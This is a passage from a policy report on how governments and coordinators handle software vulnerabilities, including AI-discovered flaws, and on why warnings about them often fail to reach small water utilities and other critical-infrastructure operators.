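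An agency that finds a new flaw submits it with a recommendation. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to object. If they can't agree, the board votes. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven more business days to do so. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews the flaw again every year, or within one business day of learning that someone else is exploiting it.

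The board considers how widely people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw, and how much harm an attack would do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. It also considers how the decision would affect relations with companies and foreign governments.

One of the criteria works against operators like the water utility. The board asks how likely owners are to install a patch, and what share of systems would stay unpatched for more than a year. If most pump controllers would stay unpatched that long, disclosure looks less useful and riskier, because attackers would learn about the flaw while the pumps stayed exposed. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a utility that can't patch until spring can still disconnect the controller if someone tells it to.

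The board can also give information only to selected organisations, which is an option between full disclosure and silence. In principle, it could tell utilities how to protect the controller while the NSA kept the flaw secret. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether it has ever done this for operators.

Moussouris doubts that the board can judge the risk at all. Even Microsoft, where she used to work, struggles to tell how many other companies have built its code into medical devices or infrastructure equipment. The board would have the same difficulty with the faulty password check, and might know that one pump company uses the check without knowing that hospitals and substations also rely on it.

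### Thirty-nine disclosures

The only published count comes from a one-page document by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Ten had come up in earlier years, so the board had previously decided to keep them secret. The law also requires ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws makers later patched, but ODNI says the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

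The page doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept. Officials have previously said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If the 29 flaws disclosed on first review in 2023 were 90% of that year's new ones, the agencies kept about three. RAND's 2017 study of a private collection found that flaws typically survived for about seven years. Keeping three a year for seven years would produce a stockpile of about 20.

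That roughly matches a 2016 estimate by Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher. Healey concluded from interviews, public documents and budget figures that the NSA probably held only dozens of flaws, according to Fortune (2016). Most people in an audience of hackers had just guessed hundreds or more.

Both estimates could be too low now. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement skip the review, although the agency has to tell the board's chair about them. When the charter came out, the civil liberties lawyer Andrew Crocker told Dark Reading that such agreements are reportedly very common in this trade. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a formal agreement can also skip the review. The rules are mostly policy, so a president can change them, but the administration has to notify the congressional intelligence committees of changes. Healey told Zero Day that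 under the Trump administration the default could easily become "keep unless there is a reason to disclose".

This year, Anthropic reported more open-source flaws in an average two days than the government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023. So the VEP can't be holding back a large share of the flaws being found. But agencies keep secret the flaws that work well against important targets, and a few dozen of those could do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones.

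### EternalBlue

The best-known case of harm from a flaw that a government kept secret involves EternalBlue, an NSA tool that attacked the file-sharing system in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years when it learned that someone had stolen the tool, and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers around the world. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, spread partly by the same method.

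The White House published the VEP charter that November. The Washington Times (2017) linked the decision to concern about the government hoarding flaws, which had grown after it lost control of those tools.

NHS Digital, the health service's computing body, sent the hospitals alerts in March and April 2017 telling them to patch. They had 59 days to do so before the attack, less than the 87 days that organisations in the Moody's data typically took to fix exploited flaws. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, most of the hospitals' computers would probably have had the fix by 2017, even if the hospitals had ignored the alerts.

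Secrecy and slow patching therefore made each other worse. An agency that keeps a flaw in equipment that takes months to patch has to warn the maker months before the flaw is stolen, though it may assume it can wait until something goes wrong.

### Could a Gold Eagle report end up with government hackers?

The NSA advises on the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so an AI developer might worry that a flaw it reports for repair will be kept for spying. The Federal Register text of the order that created the clearinghouse doesn't mention the equities process, by which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. None of the experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) mentions it either. Their worries are about money, trust and theft.

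The existing rules give a partial answer, which depends on who finds the flaw.

| How the government learns of the flaw | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| An agency or its contractor finds it, with or without AI | Yes, if it is new and not public |
| Gold Eagle finds it in its own searches | Probably, unless the work counts as open research |
| A company reports it to Gold Eagle for repair | Apparently not |
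| An agency buys it under a non-disclosure agreement | No, but the agency must tell the board's chair |

The charter's opening lines apply whenever the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities". Read literally, that could include a report from a company. But according to Zero Day, the board reviews flaws found by US agencies, their contractors and partner governments. A 2020 CISA directive forbids civilian agencies from submitting for this review any flaws that outsiders report in the agencies' own systems. The directive doesn't cover the pump controller, which belongs to a utility, but it shows the government has already seen the problem and can write a rule for it.

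The 2015 Act offers more protection. It allows federal agencies to use flaws that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a foreign ministry's computers to gather intelligence isn't on the list, though an agency's lawyers might argue that the clause about serious threats covers it. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle is "made possible" by the Act, which suggests that the administration considers most reports covered. New reports would lose that protection if Congress let the Act lapse on 11 December.

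A company that has reported a flaw can also publish it. Anthropic's deadlines apply whatever the government prefers, and CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, so officials couldn't keep the flaw in the pump controller secret for long against the finder's wishes. The greater risk is that an agency would use the flaw during the embargo, or in the months afterwards while operators were still patching. Using the flaw would give the agency a reason to want notice to operators delayed, though it wouldn't itself withhold that notice.

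Flaws that the government finds for itself, including any from Gold Eagle's own searches, are different because no outside finder can publish them. The charter exempts unclassified, federally funded research that is open to the public, and the clearinghouse's searches may or may not qualify. Under the president's order, AI developers can choose to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If the NSA used the models to look for flaws during that time, any it found should go to the board. The order lets developers set terms on how the government uses a model, so a developer could refuse to allow such searches or insist on hearing the results.

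The board isn't built for the number of flaws that would follow. Each flaw needs comments from about ten agencies, and the basic timetable takes up to 13 working days even when they all agree to disclose. At Anthropic's rate of 21 reports a day, the board would face more than 7,000 a year. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that AI discovery makes changes to the process necessary. As President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, Daniel found that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew of, and not in the way the charter required.

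AI may also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is valuable only until someone else finds it, and RAND put the chance of that at about 6% a year. If other people's models now find the same flaws within months, the agencies are leaving American operators at risk for a much shorter period of use. The government could test this by disclosing how many of the ten flaws it released on reconsideration in 2023 were released because somebody else had found them.

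The Treasury could settle most of the worry about reports from outside by publishing one sentence promising that agencies will use flaws submitted to Gold Eagle only for defence. Intelligence agencies might object to losing a source of flaws, but they would lose it anyway if AI developers stopped reporting.

### China's 48-hour rule

China has done much more to give the state early knowledge of flaws. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers are encouraged, but not required, to report flaws. They generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

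A Chinese researcher who found the faulty password check could therefore report it to the American pump company but not to CERT/CC, WaterISAC or Gold Eagle. If the company didn't answer, the researcher couldn't ask a foreign coordinator for help.

Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, to the tool's maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

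*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council think tank, found that the ministry shares vulnerability reports with China's national response team. The team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The evidence, mostly Chinese official documents, shows that the intelligence service has access to the reports, but can't show which flaws it has taken or how often.

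Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-day flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year in force. The timing is consistent with that, but those groups were already skilled at finding flaws and had other sources of them, including Chinese hacking contests. No one seems to have publicly traced a single flaw from a maker's report to an attack.

If the supplier of the password check is Chinese, the Chinese government may know about the flaw two days after the supplier does, while an American utility waits out a 45-day embargo. A coordinator who knows this should assume a higher chance that attackers already have the flaw, and warn operators sooner.

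When users need to update their software or firmware, the Chinese rule requires the maker to promptly tell those who may be affected about the risk and how to fix it, and to offer them technical support. American law mostly lacks this duty. On paper, a Chinese water plant therefore has a stronger claim to a notice than an American one, though it is hard to tell from outside how often makers comply.

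## Which operators are left out?

Small operators miss out most often. About 1% of American water systems belong to WaterISAC, and MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, has lost about 70% of its members since it started charging them. Some small operators never get a notice, and sending more notices won't help those that get them but have nobody who can act on them.

### Members and operators

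Water seems to have the widest measured gap in membership. Dewhirst (2026), a manager at Fairfax Water in Virginia who sits on WaterISAC's board, told a Senate committee in February that about 680 water and wastewater systems were members.

| Channel | Operators it could serve | Enrolled | Share | Source for enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterISAC | About 66,500 water and wastewater systems | About 680 (February 2026) | 1% | Dewhirst |
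| CISA's free scanning, water only | About 168,000 systems of every kind | 165 (July 2023) | 0.1% | WaterISAC |
| MS-ISAC | Roughly 90,000 local governments | 5,618 (June 2026) | 6% at most | Cybersecurity Dive |

The first total combines about 50,000 community water systems, which serve the same people all year, with the 16,500 wastewater systems that GAO counts. GAO counts close to 170,000 water and wastewater systems in all, but most of the others serve places like campsites and rural schools with their own wells. The MS-ISAC share is a maximum because some members, such as libraries and police departments, aren't separate governments.

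The scanning figure dates from July 2023. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that water enrolment grew by more than 200% in the two years to August 2024, though some of that growth may have come before the July 2023 count. It also reports a 201% rise across all sectors, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as "nearly doubled", so someone may have mistaken 201% of the old total for a 201% increase. Even ten times the 2023 number of water utilities would be only 1% of the total. In August 2024, 7,791 organisations from all sectors were enrolled. Their average time to fix a flaw had fallen from 60 days to 30 in two years, though the mix of organisations had also changed.

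Comparable shares for electricity, health and finance are harder to work out. The United States has about 3,300 electric utilities, according to NAWC (2026), a trade group for private water companies. All of them can use E-ISAC without paying a membership fee, but we can't infer from that how many read its notices. FS-ISAC has members in many countries and Health-ISAC's include manufacturers, so dividing their totals by the number of American banks or hospitals would give the wrong share. Corman (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in *Research-Driven Resilience* that hospitals often belong to chains that share management and computer systems. One Health-ISAC member may therefore cover dozens of hospitals. Corman also says water has the lowest ISAC participation of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

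Even in water, the number of member systems understates the centre's reach. When it passed 600 members in July 2024, WaterISAC (2024) said they served about 231 million people, nearly 70% of the population. Many water plants belong to local governments, as GAO (2026) notes, so a town outside WaterISAC may still get a warning through MS-ISAC. However, the warning might go to the town hall's IT office rather than the person who runs the pumps.

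Attackers often pick small places, so protecting the largest number of people isn't the only goal. Tisdale (2026), who worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House, gives examples from towns with fewer than 10,500 residents each. In Muleshoe, Texas, attackers made water tanks overflow. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, attackers exploited one brand of controller. In Littleton, Massachusetts, Chinese hackers stayed inside the utility's systems for at least nine months.

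### What happened when MS-ISAC started charging

MS-ISAC dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Membership was free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, when CISA's agreement expired with the Center for Internet Security, the centre's parent. The government said the work duplicated other federal programmes, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

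On the day its funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory. By June 2026 Cybersecurity Dive counted 5,618, made up of 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined separately, and 2,895 covered by their state's membership. There doesn't seem to be a newer total, but more states are paying for their local governments. Eleven states had statewide memberships in February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). There were 15 in June and 16 by the autumn.

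Public bodies covered by a statewide membership still have to enrol. Texas's purchase made more than 6,000 bodies eligible, over twice as many as were enrolled in June through all 15 statewide deals. The purchase covered membership only through November 2026, so the state has to keep paying to maintain it.

States gave different reasons for leaving. Washington cited a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided membership wasn't worth the price. Of the 1,592 member governments with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 get free or discounted membership. Thousands of other members had neither cancelled nor paid by June, and the centre had started removing them.

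MS-ISAC still gets data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before the departures. Most of the members who left were probably receiving warnings without supplying much data, so losing them makes little difference to the centre's analysts. But a notice about an AI-found flaw would need to reach these organisations.

Governments can now use a federal cybersecurity grant to pay for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But Tisdale, who helped design the grant programme, says applicants are expected to contribute money first and claim the rest back later, which small utilities often can't afford. The programme's funding is also uncertain. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the federal government to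 resume funding MS-ISAC.

### Why small operators stay out

MS-ISAC's losses show that price matters, but most utilities don't join WaterISAC even though it is cheap. Its dues start at $125 a year for systems serving fewer than 3,300 people, and Tisdale says more than 81% of community systems are that small. Membership is free for those that belong to the National Rural Water Association. A WaterISAC pilot also offers a free year to association members serving up to 10,000 people if they apply by 31 December 2026. The National Rural Water Association (2026) reports more than 31,000 members, so thousands of utilities have not joined even though they could do so for free.

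MS-ISAC may have attracted more members when it was free because it offered more than information. A town could use its tool for blocking malicious websites without reading any reports. WaterISAC mostly provides alerts, briefings and webinars, which are useful only to someone with time for them.

At many rural utilities, nobody has that time. Tisdale says one operator usually does everything, from treating the water to taking phone calls and checking meters. Some rural utilities also lack an internet connection good enough to receive alerts promptly.

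Surveys suggest that utilities know about the problem. In a 2021 survey that Dewhirst cites, 55% called cybersecurity a high priority, but only 40% assessed their cyber risks at least once a year. The American Water Works Association's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* reports that a quarter of small systems had limited ability to put security controls in place. The true share may be higher, because utilities with no one to handle security are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

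Regulation gives small water systems little reason to make time for cybersecurity. GAO says the rules on clean and safe water can take priority over cybersecurity when utilities set their budgets. Federal law requires a water system to consider cyber risks in its emergency planning only if it serves more than 3,300 people.

Contractors can also make membership seem unnecessary. If an outside firm maintains the controllers, a manager may reasonably assume that the firm also watches for flaws, while the firm may assume that it is only expected to make repairs. Engineering and consulting firms can join WaterISAC, and one that looks after thirty plants could be a more useful member than any of its customers.

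Distrust of government is harder to document. It might discourage a utility from letting CISA scan its systems, but it can't explain why so few join WaterISAC, which isn't a government body. The clearest sign of resistance is the court case over the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) attempt in 2023 to add cybersecurity to states' routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two water associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the plan. The challengers objected to the cost and questioned the agency's legal authority, so the case is weak evidence on whether utilities would ignore a federal warning.

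### How many operators does a notice protect?

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a sector's operators belong to a channel, 60% of those members read a notice in time, and 50% of those readers can act on it. The notice then protects 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%, of the sector. Out of 100 operators, 80 never get the notice, 8 get it but don't read it in time, 6 read it in time but can't act on it, and 6 are protected.

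The table shows what happens if the channel raises one of the three numbers by ten percentage points.

| Change | Share of the sector protected |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Membership rises to 30%, and new members behave like old ones | 9% |
| 70% of members read the notice in time | 7% |
| 60% of readers can act | 7.2% |
| Membership rises to 30%, but only 6% of new members read the notice and act | 6.6% |

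Of the existing members, 30% read the notice and act. The operators that haven't joined are mostly smaller and busier, so recruits may be less likely to do so. If fewer than 12% of recruits would read the notice and act, the channel gains more by helping its current members act than by recruiting, even though membership is the lowest of the three numbers.

In the water sector, by contrast, reaching more utilities comes first, even if few of them respond. WaterISAC's members make up 1% of systems, so getting every member to act would still protect only 1% of the sector. Adding ten percentage points would mean signing up more than 6,000 systems, about ten times as many as WaterISAC has gained since 2002. Sending notices through someone who already deals with the utilities would probably be quicker.

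### Regulators and trade associations

Regulators have the best contact lists because every water system has to deal with a regulator. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page passes on federal alerts about flaws that attackers are exploiting and tells utilities where to get help mitigating them. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, from the association of state credit union regulators, does something similar in finance. Neither organisation seems to have measured how many operators respond. A web page only reaches operators who visit it, so an email to each utility's registered contact would be better.

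The EPA's figures are closer to a count of protected operators than anything the sharing centres publish. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency found flaws at 277 water systems that year and worked with each utility to fix them. The EPA says it directly eliminated 350 flaws. There was no control group, and 277 systems is a tiny part of the sector. The EPA has told GAO that it has little power over cybersecurity at wastewater plants and small drinking water systems, so it depends on their cooperation.

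Regulators can also give operators a reason to read notices. New York's financial regulator has advised firms to review whether AI means they need to find and fix flaws faster, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A bank that expects an examiner to ask about its patching will read a warning more carefully, but it may also be less willing to admit that it can't patch.

Trade associations reach far more water utilities than WaterISAC does. The National Rural Water Association has about 45 times as many members as WaterISAC has water systems, and it already sends people to help small utilities with equipment and regulations. Those people could carry a short list of dangerous controllers and check for them during visits. Tisdale wants Congress to fund travelling cybersecurity specialists who would do this full time. The American Water Works Association covers larger utilities, and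 its more than 4,300 member utilities supply roughly 80% of North America's drinking water, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

### Makers, contractors and insurers

The maker can warn only the affected operators if it knows who they are. In Aliquippa the attackers targeted one brand of controller, so a message to that brand's customers would have reached the utilities at risk. If the invented pump company sells through dealers, it could require each dealer to forward urgent notices and report how many customers had confirmed receiving them. The dealers would not have to give the maker their customer lists.

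A maintenance contractor can also make the change. One engineer who reads the notice about the pump controller could block the connection at thirty plants. Nobody seems to have tested this. In the most similar experiments, internet providers didn't fix exposed power-grid devices, and warning hosting companies worked no better than warning website owners. But maintenance contractors, unlike those companies, are paid to look after the vulnerable equipment.

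A utility could write the job into its contract, for example by requiring the contractor to follow the maker's advisories and call the utility within two working days if one applies. Dewhirst says the EPA has produced a checklist for judging suppliers' security before a purchase, and such a clause would fit well there. The contractor will charge for this, but probably much less than a new employee would cost.

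Insurers have a financial interest in preventing attacks on their customers, and could push some operators to join a channel. They consider ISAC membership when deciding on cover, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so local governments that leave MS-ISAC may struggle to keep affordable insurance or to get a claim paid. Utilities without cyber insurance don't face this pressure, and an insurer can also simply drop a risky customer.

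### State programmes

California's AI Cyber Defense Program is supposed to use AI to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor Newsom's office, 2026) places it in the state's existing cybersecurity centre and promises local governments and infrastructure operators more access to AI-based defences. Every state agency must also appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. Officials have 120 days from the August announcement to complete a plan (Gizmodo, 2026), so it is due around 8 December and there are no results yet.

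The announcement doesn't explain how a small utility would get a warning. California could send warnings using its drinking water regulator's contact list, and could ask each utility to list the controllers it owns when it next files routine paperwork.

Texas is trying a more hands-on approach with Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that began on 31 August and gives poorer water utilities free help from security and technology companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The companies include Microsoft, Google and Dragos, a specialist in industrial equipment. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* describes it as the first state pilot in a White House programme, and federal officials may extend it to other states. The organisers should publish how many flaws the utilities fixed and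 how many utilities were still protected after the free help ended.

Both states are expanding while the federal government plans to do less. The administration's 2027 budget would cut CISA's spending on work with operators and other partners by about 65%, according to GAO. A state with its own cyber command can make up for some of that, but many states don't have one.

### Operators that hear but can't act

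Dewhirst cites 2024 research that identified exposed water devices and found that anyone could control more than half of them without logging in. A plant whose controller requires no password needs someone to come and take the controller off the internet, and a notice about a faulty password check won't help the plant.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot that combined training with personal coaching. Utilities trained 551 employees and contractors across 27 states and territories, and the institute concluded that small utilities need hands-on help as well as free materials. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) makes the same argument. The pilot required utilities to write security policies and a response plan, which is useful preparation, but completing a course doesn't show that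 a utility can deal with a flaw in a controller.

The Institute for Security and Technology has two projects for operators with little security capacity. The Fragile Foundations Sprint deals with AI-driven disruption at what the institute calls "cyber-poor operators" of services that lives depend on. UnDisruptable27 works with hospitals and the water systems that supply them. Its engineers look for affordable changes that limit the damage if an attack succeeds, so the utility doesn't have to keep up with every new flaw. In May, UnDisruptable27 was halfway through its pilot. Nick Leiserson, who leads the institute's cybersecurity centre, has since asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" in testimony titled *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*.

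Corman thinks AI may soon make the internet too dangerous for many water systems, at least for a while. Disconnecting a controller from the internet protects it against remote attacks through both published flaws and those nobody has found yet. But somebody then has to drive to the pump house when an alarm goes off, even at night. That may be worthwhile for a utility with one pump house and no security staff, but it will be much harder for one with forty sites spread over a county.

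### Poorer countries

Published evidence on operators in poorer countries is scarce. These operators can read CISA's advisories and the European vulnerability database for free, but usually in a foreign language and without a sector centre to explain what a flaw means for a water plant. Some countries have no national CERT, and others have one with only a few staff.

These operators' equipment can also be harder to trace. If a utility buys a used pump controller from abroad, the maker's records may still show the first owner, and the utility may have no service contract. These operators are also less likely to get early notice, because a coordinator trying to limit how many operators are told under embargo will tend to choose those it already knows.

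The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could indirectly help operators outside the EU. It requires manufacturers to notify users when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. Once a manufacturer has written that notice, it could send a translation to its dealers in Kenya or Bolivia at very little extra cost, though the Act doesn't appear to require this for controllers sold only outside the EU.
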